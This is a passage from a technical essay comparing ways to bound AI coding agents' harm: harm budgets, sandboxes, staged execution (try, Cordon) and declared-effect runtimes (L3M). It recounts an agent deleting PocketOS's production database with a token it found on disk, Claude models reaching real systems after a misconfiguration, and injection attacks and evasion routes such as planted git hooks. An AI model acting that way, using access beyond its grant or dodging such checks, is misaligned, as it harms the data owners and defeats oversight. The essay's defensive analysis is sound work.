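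For an opaque command with wide access, nobody can put a useful number on h. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term *blast radius* for everything that one mistake can reach before the agent needs new authorisation. This includes whatever the agent's credentials, file permissions and network routes give it access to, and a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it.

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The call was one `curl` command. According to Railway, as reported in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole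 account. A $10 budget that charged $0.50 for the command would have allowed it.

### Charging for harm

A runtime could instead give an agent a budget for harm and deduct the harm each action might do. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed rationing access to secret documents with risk tokens (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*). *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1, and once the total reaches a limit set by the commander, a human must reauthorise the agent.

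*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) develops the idea into a full accounting system. The charge for an effect is its *residual loss*, the loss that remains after every available refund, repair or cancellation. Because nobody knows this loss in advance, the runtime charges a high estimate, such as the 95th percentile, which the real loss should exceed only 5% of the time.

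The residual loss from the same command can change over time. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the interface the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there, so the same command would now have a much lower residual loss. The loss was uncertain even after the deletion. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, whereas Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of it.

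A trusted service, not the agent, calculates from the tool's specification how much of the budget a request will use. A registry classifies the request's effect using evidence such as the tool's identity and the address it calls. An agent can propose a non-refundable payment, but it can't label the payment refundable to make it use less of the budget.

Every charge counts against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the *tenant*, the organisation that owns the agents. Suppose an action's charge is $10,400, and the agent has $20,000 left, the workflow $60,000 and the tenant $8,000. The runtime refuses the action because the tenant's budget is too low. If all three budgets could cover the charge, the runtime would reserve $10,400 from each in one operation, so that no other agent could use the same money. It would confirm the charge when the action went through, or return the money if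 the agent cancelled.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the design in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place a limited number of orders in a given period, each worth up to $50,000, and the company will tolerate a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day. The median order is about $15,000, and on average the company can recover 75% of an order's value.

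The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. Normally, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, which produces about 25 proposals a day across the fleet. Then a supplier's price alert raises the chance to 5% for 50 steps, which adds about 125 proposals. Each order is sensible on its own and within the agent's limits.

With only the per-agent checks, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about 0.48 times that amount. We can reproduce the 0.48 with orders of $20,000. The 95th-percentile loss is 52% of the order, so the runtime deducts $10,400 from the budget for each order and approves 24 before the $250,000 runs out. The average loss on 24 orders is 24 × $5,000 = $120,000, which is 0.48 times the tolerance.

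As the fleet grew, losses under the per-agent checks rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Under the shared budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance. The ratio rose under the per-agent checks because the researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000 while they added agents, and the overdraw grew in proportion to the fleet. If a company had raised its tolerance in step with its fleet, its losses would have stayed near 2.4 times the tolerance, still more than it could tolerate.

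Alternatives to the shared budget did worse. With a circuit breaker that halts the fleet once losses reach the limit, losses exceeded the limit by 3% even with instant measurements, and reached 2.2 times the limit when measurements were 50 steps late. Per-agent checks let through all of a $1.5 million transfer when an attacker split it into many small ones. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker split the transfer.

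### When the price is wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler claim success only for "correctly charged" runs. In the main experiment the prices were correct by construction, because the researchers chose both the distribution of losses and the charge calculated from it. They then introduced errors:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| The runtime charges half the correct price | Losses exceed the limit in 32% of runs |
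| The runtime charges four times the correct price | Only 5% of the proposed value goes through |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | Losses exceed the limit in 77% of runs |
| The price alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | Losses exceed the limit in 59% of runs |

In the last error, each price was set honestly and was right for an ordinary day, but the event that made every agent buy also made every purchase harder to reverse. In the example with 24 orders, the average loss rises to 24 × $15,000 = $360,000, while the runtime records $249,600. Detecting the change and raising prices helped only when done almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs.

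The design therefore has a bound on declared charges, which the runtime can enforce and which has the same proof as the spending limit. It also has a bound on real losses, which depends on the prices.

### Pricing an opaque command

Suppose the agent with access to the $500,000 database has a harm budget of $10,000 and proposes to run `sh cleanup.sh`. Somebody has to decide how much of that budget the script would use.

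If the agent or the script declares the price of its own command, the price might be $5. The budget would then allow 2,000 such commands, any of which could delete the database. This could happen even with an honest agent. Techzine reports that the token in the PocketOS case was meant for a limited function, so a price based on that purpose would have been far too low.

If the runtime assumes the worst, it prices the command at $500,000 and refuses it. Raising the budget to $500,000 would allow exactly one command, even if that command were `ls`. The irreversibility budget leads to the same result, because its registry gives an effect it can't identify the highest charge of any matching type, and a script could match any type.

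The runtime could also estimate the price. Suppose it correctly estimates that scripts like this one delete the database one time in 1,000 and otherwise do no harm. If it charges the 95th-percentile loss, the price is $0, because more than 95% of such scripts do no harm. Running 200 of them would carry an 18% chance of losing the database, yet the budget would never fall. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a percentile may be the wrong measure and say their design can use others.

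Charging each script's average loss avoids a price of zero. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000 is an average loss of $500, so a $10,000 budget allows 20 scripts. This keeps the average total loss within the budget but leaves a 2% chance of losing 50 times the budget. If the true rate is one deletion in 100 scripts, the runtime still charges $500 per script, but the chance of such a loss rises to 18%.

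A stronger guarantee needs much higher prices. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the reasoning insurers use when they hold reserves against possible claims. Let αᵢ be the probability that the loss from action i exceeds its price. If these probabilities add up to at most α, the probability that total losses stay within the total charged is at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence over 200 commands, with the same allowance for each, each price can have at most a 0.025% chance (0.05 / 200) of being too low. The script deletes the database 0.1% of the time, which is above that limit, so its price has to return to $500,000, the full loss from the deletion.

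Chen's system avoids this problem by accepting only actions with typed specifications and never giving the model its own credentials. When a request is unclear, the system charges the highest price among the request's most plausible readings. A request to run a script is clear, but it doesn't limit what the script does.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, tested a budget based on estimated risk. Their system combines fixed rules with a language model's risk score, samples several possible outcomes of each step and gives the worst ones extra weight. All steps draw on one budget. With Llama3-70B as the agent, malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded 87.75% of the time with no defence and 43.50% with the system. For instructions hidden in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 45.50% to 13.95%. These reductions are useful, but many attacks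 still fit within the budget. Giving the worst outcomes extra weight can't help if the sample doesn't include them, and ten samples have about a 1% chance of including an outcome that happens one time in 1,000.

### Pricing what the command can reach

The worst-case harm h becomes manageable if something other than the command's text limits it. Suppose a sandbox lets `sh cleanup.sh` access a scratch folder worth $200 and blocks everything else, including the network. The worst case is now $200, so a $10,000 budget allows 50 such commands and total harm stays within $10,000. The runtime doesn't need to know what the script does, but the sandbox must work and the $200 estimate must be right. The estimate would be too low if, for example, somebody had left the only copy of a contract in the folder.

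Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets prices by resource in this way. Before the agent starts, its operators score each resource from 0 to 1, according to how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. The default formula is:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. A runtime could score an opaque command by adding the scores of everything it can reach. With a limit of 1, a command that can reach the calendar entry and the document would use 0.54. If it could also reach the database, the total would be 1.42 and the runtime would refuse the command.

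Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for access by the minute. An agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others, which expire automatically. More powerful permissions cost more. In one example, reading a project's code costs 1.5 units a minute, while permission to both read and change it costs 12, so an agent pays less if it requests write access only when it has a fix ready.

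The researchers say their budget "limits exposure rather than harm". An agent can publish a secret within seconds of gaining access, before the charge has grown. They therefore recommend forbidding access that could do irreversible damage, or requiring a person to approve each use. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius. The paper similarly concludes from this model that neither reviewing actions nor being able to undo them can replace removing the agent's means of doing irreversible harm.

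Parkinson and colleagues' budget also covers only permissions that the runtime issued. They call this their most demanding assumption, and the PocketOS agent would have broken it by using a token already on the disk.

### Many small actions

Once prices have a sound basis, a harm budget can limit risk that builds up over many actions, which checks on single actions miss. Suppose an agent may open one customer's folder per command, and a leak of any one folder would cost $200. The agent could open 1,000 customers' folders and put $200,000 at risk while every command passed its check. A $10,000 harm budget would stop the agent after 50 folders, or after 50 in total if ten agents shared the budget.

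Different agents are also likely to make the same mistake. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them produced the same external effect. Separate checks would treat each effect as an isolated event.

The total has to cover the right period, though. Muruaga's system keeps records by session, so it missed an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another. A shared budget can also stop legitimate work. In the purchasing simulation, the budget approved only 14% of the orders prompted by the price alert, and once the money was gone, ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. An attacker could cause the same stoppage by deliberately using up the budget. Giving each workflow its own smaller budget limited the damage. When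 one workflow misbehaved, the neighbouring workflow completed 89% of its work instead of 48%.

An exhausted budget can also alert a person to a pattern. Parkinson and colleagues work through a case in which a hidden instruction tells an agent to collect its user's private code while it is summarising public bug reports. The agent requests temporary read access to one private repository a minute, and each request uses more of the budget than the one before. The budget covers eight requests. The runtime then combines the remaining requests into a single question for the owner, who has to decide whether a summary of bug reports requires access to 22 more private repositories.

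## How much can be recovered by running the command in a confined copy?

Even if a runtime can't determine what `sh cleanup.sh` will change, it can restrict what the script can change. It can also run the script on a private copy of the files, inspect the changes, and then apply them to the real files or discard them. This second method is called *staging*.

### What a sandbox guarantees

Let W be the set of things that a sandbox lets a command write to. As in the havoc rule, the runtime has to assume that the command could leave anything in W with any value, but everything outside W stays as it was. For an invariant I, the weakest precondition is:

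wp(havoc(W), I) = ∀W. I

Here ∀W means "for every combination of values that the things in W could take". If nothing in W appears in I, the right-hand side is just I, so the invariant holds after the command if it held before. This is called a *frame argument*, where the frame is the part of the state that a step leaves unchanged. It works no matter how opaque the command is. The limit on charges holds for the same reason.

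Suppose the sandbox makes only the folder `/work/project` writable, and the company's payroll file, `/payroll/salaries.csv`, lies outside it. Three rules hold before an opaque command runs:

| Rule | What it mentions | Is it certain to hold afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| `salaries.csv` has not changed since this morning | Only the payroll file | Yes |
| The project has a `tests` folder | Only the project | No, the command may delete the folder |
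| The total in the project's `costs.txt` equals the sum of the salaries | Both | No, the command may change `costs.txt` |

The sandbox protects nothing inside the project, so the command can delete the source code, along with its version history if that is in the same folder. A developer can make W smaller, but an agent whose task is to repair the project must be able to write to it.

W can also be larger than it looks. If the project folder contains a hard link to `salaries.csv`, which is a second name for the same file, a command can change the payroll through the link. If the payroll is in a database and the command can connect to the database server, it can change the payroll through the server, even though it can't write to the database's files. The frame argument is valid only if W includes everything the command can change, directly or through another program.

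The guarantee holds only while the sandbox applies. An opaque command could leave a script in the project that somebody later runs without a sandbox. Git, for example, automatically runs scripts called *hooks* at certain moments, such as before each commit. If the command plants a hook and the user then commits from a terminal outside the sandbox, the hook runs with the user's permissions and can change the payroll file.

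A command can leak salaries without breaking the rule that the payroll file, `salaries.csv`, must not change. If the command can read the file, it can copy the salaries into the project folder, and the next upload of the project will publish them.

### What the sandbox depends on

The trusted base of this guarantee includes the operating system's kernel, which usually enforces the restrictions. A flaw in the kernel may let a process write outside W. The configuration also has to be right, since a developer who makes `/` writable instead of `/work/project` has put the payroll file inside W. If the command can read credentials and the network rules let it reach the accounts they open, W includes those accounts too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations after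 a misconfiguration left supposedly offline test machines connected to the internet.

Developers can reduce the dependence on the host's kernel. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities over ten years in Docker, a common container system in which commands share the host's kernel, and rates five as highly severe. It counts only one in gVisor, a program that handles most of a command's operating system requests instead of passing them to the host's kernel. These counts are a rough guide, because people find more flaws in software that more people examine. Virtual machines give each command a separate kernel, but they make it harder for an agent to work with files on the host.

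ClawLess is a design for turning a formal policy into restrictions of this kind. The policy assigns permissions, such as reading and writing, over files, processes and network connections. It assigns them separately to the agent, to scripts that the agent downloads and to the monitor that supervises both. The system works in four steps:

1. A developer writes the policy in logic, for example that the agent has no permissions for any file under `/payroll`.
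2. A solver, a program that finds out whether logical conditions can all hold together, checks the developer's configuration against the policy. It raises an alarm if, say, downloaded scripts have a permission that the agent lacks.
3. A compiler translates the permissions into rules about *system calls*, the requests through which a process asks the kernel to open a file or send data. Some calls need two permissions. `sendfile` copies data straight from a file to a network connection, so it requires permission to read the file and to write to the connection.
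4. While the agent works, small programs intercept each system call and compare it with the rules.

Under one of ClawLess's rules, an agent that has read a sensitive file may no longer write to outgoing connections. This is Schneider's ban on sending after reading, applied to system calls. A policy that ignored the agent's history would have to forbid either reading or sending from the start, whereas this rule lets an agent download what it needs before opening a payroll file. The rule still blocks an agent that has to read salaries and then report them to the tax office.

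ClawLess can let an agent refer to a password without reading it, so the agent can use a service while the password stays out of the text the model receives.

The solver checks only that the configuration satisfies the policy, which is less than the term "formally verified policies" in the paper's abstract may suggest. It doesn't check that the compiler's table of system calls is complete, or that the intercepting programs work. Linux has several calls that do almost the same thing, such as `open` and `openat`, and if the table omitted one, a command could use it to avoid the rules.

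Lu and colleagues assume that agents can attack any security mechanism and will eventually become malicious. They also assume that gVisor and the other components they rely on have no flaws, though they concede that no software or hardware is flawless. The guarantee depends entirely on this second assumption, and they can only keep the amount of trusted code small. They report no tests, so there is no evidence yet of how much harm ClawLess blocks or how much useful work it prevents.

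### Running the command on a copy

Staging helps inside W, where a sandbox offers nothing. Let s be the real state of the project. The runtime proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a private copy of s.
2. It runs the command on the copy.
3. It lists the differences, Δ, between the copy and s.
4. It tests the invariants on apply(Δ, s), the state that would result from making the same changes to the real files.
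5. If they hold, it applies Δ. Otherwise it discards the copy.

ClampAI's kernel performs the same last two steps on declared effects. Under staging, the runtime builds the list by measuring what the command did, so nobody has to predict the effects. In the customer folder, the list for `cleanup.sh` might contain two deleted log files and a deleted `customers.db`. Deleting the database violates the invariant, so the runtime discards the copy. Rollback then works for real files too, because the real database never changed.

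With both versions of a file, we can also write better rules than checking whether the file exists or matches a fingerprint. For example, a rule can require the new database to contain at least 99% of the old records. This rule would reject an empty file with the same name but allow an ordinary update. It would also allow a script that swaps two customers' bank details, since the number of records stays the same.

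The runtime has to test the changes themselves, not just whether the command succeeded. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that keeps the new state if a command succeeds and preserves the old one if it fails. This rule undoes the changes made by a script that crashes halfway, but it would keep the deletion made by `rm customers.db`, because that command succeeds. To prevent such deletions, the system relies on a separate check that classifies commands as safe, unsafe or uncertain before they run, which again requires predicting their effects.

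Once the recorded changes have passed, the runtime must apply them rather than run the command again. A script that chooses files by date or at random could delete different files on the second run. Applying the recorded changes also removes most of what a malicious script could gain by detecting the copy and behaving well there, because the real files then receive the harmless changes it made in the copy.

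The real files may also change while the command is working on the copy. Suppose a coworker adds 20 customers to the database during that time. If the runtime replaces the real file with the script's version, those 20 records are lost even though every check passed. The runtime has to lock the real files or check again for changes to them just before applying the script's changes. It also has to end any background processes the command started, because they could alter the copy after the inspection.

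### `try`, the tool formerly called ef

Lamprou and colleagues called their tool ef only while their paper was under anonymous review; its public name is `try`. The final version of the paper, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), won a best-paper award at OSDI, an operating systems conference, in July 2026.

To use the tool, you put its name in front of a command, as in `try sh cleanup.sh`. The tool avoids copying the whole disk by using a *union filesystem*, which shows several layers of files as if they were one. The lower layer holds the real files, and the upper layer starts empty. When the script reads `customers.db`, it gets the real file from the lower layer. If it changes the file, the new version goes into the upper layer. If it deletes the file, a marker in the upper layer hides the real file from the script, but the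 file stays on the disk. When the script ends, the upper layer contains only the changes, and `try` lists them and prompts you to choose whether to apply them.

This method can handle the clean-up command from the Steam example, because the user can see from the list of changes which of the two possible results the command would have. In the dangerous case, the list begins with the deletion of `/home` and `/etc`, and the user can refuse.

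`try` also gives the user more control than a simple choice between applying and discarding:

- **Hiding.** The user can hide chosen files from the command. The researchers tested this on five software projects with harmful hooks, one of which tried to copy `/etc/passwd` into the project's public description. With that file hidden, the commits went through without it.
- **Stacking.** The user can save one command's changes as a layer and run the next command on top of it. A program can be compiled in one step and linked in the next before anything reaches the real files, and an agent's whole series of commands can stay provisional in the same way.
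- **Selective application.** The user can apply some changes and drop the rest.

Applying only some of a command's changes can break an invariant that the full set satisfies. `try` lists a renamed file as one deletion and one creation. If a script moves `customers.db` to `archive/customers.db`, the full list satisfies an invariant that the file must exist at one of those paths. If the user applies only the deletion, the file exists at neither. Lamprou and colleagues warn that a partial selection can leave the files inconsistent, for example when it includes a new file but omits the new folder that contains it. The runtime therefore has to test the invariants on the selected changes before applying them.

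In the researchers' benchmarks, applying the changes left the filesystem identical to what an ordinary run produced. The file-copying program `rsync` has a "dry-run" mode that reports what it would do without doing it. With one logging option, this mode left out effects that `try` recorded, so the measured list was more accurate in that case.

The cost in time depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Time under `try` |
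|---|---|
| An ordinary run, across the benchmarks | 1.0 to 8.3 times as long |
| An ordinary run of five scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times as long |
| The commands' own dry-run modes | 4.9 to 82.6 times as long |
| A Docker container, including copying files in and out | 1.1 to 225.7 times faster |

The large ratios in the third row come from very short times. A built-in dry run took 0.03 seconds on average because it skips the real work, while `try` took 0.26 seconds to do the work and discard the result. A bare `echo`, which only prints text, takes 0.165 seconds under `try`, so 200 such commands would take an agent about 33 seconds. Commands that create many files take longer. With 10,000 small files, one stage of the clean-up alone took 6.3 seconds.

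Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against mistakes and accidents, and they explicitly exclude malicious programs that know about the tool and attempt to evade it. The tool's project page, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns users not to run commands they don't already trust, because `try` is not a full sandbox and lets all network calls through. An option now cuts off the network, but users have to turn it on. The guarantee for invariants needs a complete list of changes, and a program that evades `try` may make changes that are missing from the list. An agent that reads web pages can pick up such a program, so its runtime would need a stronger sandbox around the copy.

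Even a complete list of changes can be too long for a person to check. Lamprou and colleagues offer an add-on that has a language model summarise the changes, most important first. A user who relies on the summary can miss a deleted database if the model overlooks it among thousands of temporary files. Ordinary software can check an invariant against the full list without relying on the model's summary.

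Some changes are harmful even though no rule forbids them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which runs each command that a coding agent proposes in a container without network access and then gives an approver a report of its effects. The approver decides whether the user's task permits those effects. This review can catch a deletion that no invariant mentions, but the approver's judgement can be wrong, so it adds nothing to the proof.

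### Cordon stages files and messages together

An agent's task usually involves more than files. Cordon, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to hold back everything an agent does during a task until the system has checked it as a whole. Suppose the agent investigates an outage, writes a note on how to fix it and notifies colleagues in a chat channel. Cordon puts the note in *shadow files*, a private version of the workspace that the agent's later commands can read. It puts the chat message in an *outbox*, along with the message's destination, the authority for sending it and a record of the earlier results that contributed to it.

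At the end of the task, Cordon checks the files, the messages and the connections between them. In the earlier example, where a secret key travels from a log to a chat channel, the message is still in the outbox when Cordon traces it back to the log. If the check succeeds, Cordon records what it is about to do, applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

For shell commands, Cordon combines staging with confinement. It copies the working folder, applies the changes staged so far to the copy, and runs the command with write access only to that copy. Network access is off by default. If a tool is declared as needing the network, Cordon sends its traffic through a local program that allows only listed addresses.

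In one test case, which resembles the customer folder, a clean-up command deletes many files inside a folder where the agent may write. A sandbox would allow this because every deletion is inside W. Cordon counts the deletions in the staged copy and discards them because they exceed the policy's limit.

Cordon either rejects calls that can't specify their resources or effects, or records them as violations of its boundary. Rejection preserves the guarantee, but the agent loses a tool. Recording a violation gives investigators evidence, but the effect may already have happened. A log of violations doesn't satisfy effect exclusivity, the condition in Moon and Varshney's proof. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to operations that stay within Cordon and whose effects it can observe.

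### How well Cordon did in tests

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as changing a sensitive file or sending out a secret.

| System | Stopped before taking effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The result shows that the design handles the problems it was made for, but it is much weaker evidence about other problems. The researchers built the workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, and the tests define violations by the same conditions that Cordon enforces. The competing systems were the researchers' own adapters, which may be weaker than products that use the same ideas. Even if the 45 workflows were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect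 score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

The rollback tests used five scripted failures in 15 trials. Cordon discarded the failed changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent's work could continue correctly in all 15. Restoring the files with Git's `restore` or `reset` took 11 to 12 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue correctly in any trial. Adding Git's `clean` command removed the leftover files, and the work could then continue in 12 trials. The other three involved changed file permissions, which Git did not restore.

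Cordon's rollback is fast partly because it does the bookkeeping beforehand. The failed step, rollback and check together took a median of 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. On the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a person approved every request, including the wait for approval. On parts of two standard benchmarks with harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

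Copying the working folder delays the start of each command, and larger folders take longer to copy. To limit the delay, Cordon leaves some large or frequently changing folders out of its snapshots, including `node_modules`, which holds installed JavaScript packages, and `.git`, which holds a project's version history. The list of changes that Cordon checks would therefore omit anything a command changed in those folders. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which use Git constantly and could damage the history or plant a hook in `.git`.

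### Information that the agent has already read

Discarding a copy removes the command's changes but leaves its output in the model's context. If an opaque script prints the payroll file, the agent could include the salaries in its next message, whether the runtime finds no forbidden change or finds one and discards the copy.

If somebody knows in advance which files are sensitive, a runtime can prevent this by hiding them from the command, as `try` allows. CAPER, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, holds back a command's output until the approver has decided, so the output of a rejected command never reaches the agent. An approved command can still print more than the task requires.

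Cordon instead tries to track information by recording which results went into each later step. This is hard when a language model performs the step in between, because a message about staffing costs might draw on the salaries or only on the user's question, and its wording may not show which. The runtime blocks harmless messages if it treats every later message as derived from the payroll file, but it misses some leaks if it records a connection only when it finds clear evidence. Chen and colleagues don't claim to prove that no secret can influence what leaves the system.

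### Commands that need a reply

Many commands can't finish on a copy because they need a response from an outside system. Suppose a script books a flight, receives a confirmation number and writes it to the travel plan. Without network access, the booking fails and the list of changes describes the failed run. With network access, the airline takes the booking before the runtime has a list of changes to check. An outbox can't solve the problem because the confirmation number doesn't exist until the request goes out.

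An outbox works for a chat message because the agent can continue without a reply. The runtime must also receive the message as a separate item, which doesn't happen when a script sends it directly with `curl`.

A download can leak data even when it comes from an approved source. *Shall We Approve?* suggests allowing approved sources such as package registries, since whatever they return goes into the container and disappears if the runtime restores the snapshot. Restoring the snapshot removes the reply but cannot undo the request, which has already left the machine. A script can put a salary into the name of the package it requests, and whoever operates the registry can read it. Allowing only trusted addresses reduces this risk only as far as their operators can be trusted.

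Other systems that the agent uses need their own form of staging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a filesystem that handles an agent's file changes within a session, and notes that agents also change databases, web applications and cloud services. A runtime could give a script a copy of a database, but it can't make a private copy of a bank's or an airline's systems, and a test account there shows only what the real service would probably do.

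### After release

Staging is one way to handle the output commit problem, because it delays the irreversible step until after the check. If the check misses a mistake and Cordon releases the message, the only remedy left is compensation.

Suppose Cordon releases a $500 payment and the machine crashes before it records the result. After the restart, Cordon's files don't show whether the bank received the request. Sending it again might pay the invoice twice, but not sending it might leave the invoice unpaid. Cordon resends the payment only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not go through. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to investigate, with a record of what it tried to send and where.

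## What is gained and lost by replacing the shell with actions that declare their effects?

A sandbox or a private copy leaves `sh cleanup.sh` opaque and limits the damage it can do. A developer could instead take the shell away and give the agent narrower actions, such as listing a folder or deleting one file. To clear out old logs, the agent would then write a small program:

```
for f in list_files("tmp"):
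    if f.endswith(".log"):
        delete_file(f)
```

The agent's program can be arbitrarily complex, but it can delete a file only by calling `delete_file`. The runtime receives each call separately, with the path as an argument, before the file is deleted. If one call names `customers.db`, the runtime can refuse it and allow the others. With bash, the runtime would have received all the deletions as a single step.

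This works only if the program has no other way to reach the disk. The agent also can't do anything that nobody has written an action for, and PocketFlow's interface has just four kinds of action. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an agent runtime from Amazon with a much larger set of actions. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs, so they could prove theorems about checks in the code that actually runs.

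### Effect classes and tokens

A tool in L3M can open a file or a network connection only through an *effect class*, a fixed set of operations on one part of the world. For example, `FsReadEffects` covers reading files, `FsWriteEffects` covers changing them, and `NetEffects` covers network requests. If a tool's type mentions only `NetEffects`, the compiler rejects any code in the tool that writes a file. A tool's footprint in L3M is the list of effect classes it uses. This is coarser than a full footprint because it doesn't specify which files the tool changes.

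A *capability token* is a value that a tool must present with each operation, and it specifies where the operation may act. The file token lists the folders where the agent may write, the Git token lists the branches and remote repositories it may push to, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. If the network token lists only `docs.python.org`, a request to any other address fails before it leaves the machine.

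The tokens come from a *grant*, a record of what the agent may do. A person writes the first grant. When an agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in its grant and offers the model only the tools that those tokens cover. An agent without network permission has no tool for fetching web pages, so the model cannot carry out a malicious instruction to fetch one. If the agent starts a helper, the runtime checks that the helper's grant is no wider than the agent's.

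All this depends on tools being unable to make their own tokens or bypass the effect classes. A checker runs in every build and rejects code that does either, such as a tool that writes straight to `/etc/passwd`. Only a short list of modules may call the operating system. Eisenach and colleagues enforce these restrictions through the build but have not proved that code cannot get around them, so the checker and the listed modules are part of the trusted base.

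### Which calls need a review

L3M sorts tools into tiers by how well it can undo their effects. The tiers are "jail" for tools that only read, "tame" for tools whose effects the runtime can reverse, "feral" for tools where the runtime can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the change, and "wild" for tools whose effects are irreversible. A tool with several effect classes gets the tier of its least reversible class.

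One rule can then lower the tier. A tool counts as tame, even when its effects are permanent, if tokens limit the reach of every class it uses, because a person accepted that reach when setting the scope. By default, L3M reviews only calls that it can't undo and that no token limits.

| Action | Can L3M undo it? | Does a token limit its reach? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the agent's folders | Nothing to undo | Yes | Jail |
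| Change a file in the agent's folders | Yes | Yes | Tame |
| Push commits to a listed repository | No | Yes | Tame |
| Fetch a page from a listed host | No | Yes | Tame |
| Run a container step without network access | No | Yes | Tame |
| Run a shell command in a sandbox without network access | No | No | Wild |
| Run a shell command with no sandbox | No | No | Wild |

The sandboxed shell is in the wild tier even though it has no network access. L3M keeps no record it could use to undo a command's changes, and no token describes what a command can reach. So the default is to review every call, even `ls`.

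A command inside a container step is just as opaque, but L3M rates the step as tame, apparently because a container plan fixes in advance which folders the step can access. For example, when the agent runs a program it has built, the program can write only to a new output folder. This is the frame argument again, and it holds only if the container software enforces the plan, which Eisenach and colleagues state as an assumption.

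L3M gives any class missing from its register the worst rating, irreversible and unbounded, which is the opposite of ClampAI's choice for missing effects.

A tame action can still do harm. An agent that is allowed to push to a public repository can publish a password there without review, and nobody can take it back. The agent can also delete `customers.db` if the file is in one of the agent's own folders, because L3M can restore it, but the rule that the file must always exist would be broken until L3M did so. A runtime with declared actions could enforce that rule by checking each deletion, but L3M's tiers don't.

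The review starts with a second language model, which reads the call and the agent's reason for it and labels the call safe or wild. It may also suggest a tame alternative, such as L3M's own search tool in place of `grep -rn TODO src/`. The agent can then keep the call, switch to another or withdraw it. If it keeps a call labeled wild, the two models have one more exchange, and a person decides only if they still disagree. If nobody is present, L3M refuses the call by default.

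Like anyone else reading a command's text, the reviewer can't tell from `sh cleanup.sh` what the script will do. Eisenach and colleagues treat the tokens as the security boundary and the review as an extra precaution.

### A proved undo for file edits

Before a file tool changes a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git's object store, the database where Git keeps versions of files. Rewinding the agent to an earlier turn restores the files that its tools have changed since, whereas ClampAI's rollback does not restore the files themselves.

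The proof describes an edit as a pair of contents, old and new. Applying the edit succeeds only if the file has the old contents, and it leaves the new ones. The reverse edit swaps the pair. For any edit o and state s:

if apply(o, s) = s′, then apply(reverse(o), s′) = s

Suppose the agent changes a file from "draft" to "final". The reverse edit restores "draft" only if the file is still "final". If a coworker has meanwhile changed the file to "signed", the reverse edit in this model fails instead of erasing the coworker's work.

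Another theorem states that a saved file reads back as exactly the bytes that the edit replaced. It relies on a *named assumption*, which is a statement about the outside world that appears in the theorem as an explicit condition. The assumption is accompanied by the observations that would disprove it. Here, it is that Git's object store returns the bytes it was given. A corrupted disk could make this false, but anyone who reads the theorem can see that the undo depends on it.

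There is also a time limit, because Git eventually deletes old data that nothing refers to. The theorem covers only changes made through L3M's file tools, not those made by shell commands such as `sh cleanup.sh`.

### Programs that state their permissions

L3M lets an agent write its own tools in Lean instead of writing shell scripts. To count the TODO comments in a project, for example, the agent can write a program whose type lists `FsReadEffects` as the only class it needs. The program can read a thousand files in a loop without calling the model for each one, and it needs no review because it changes nothing.

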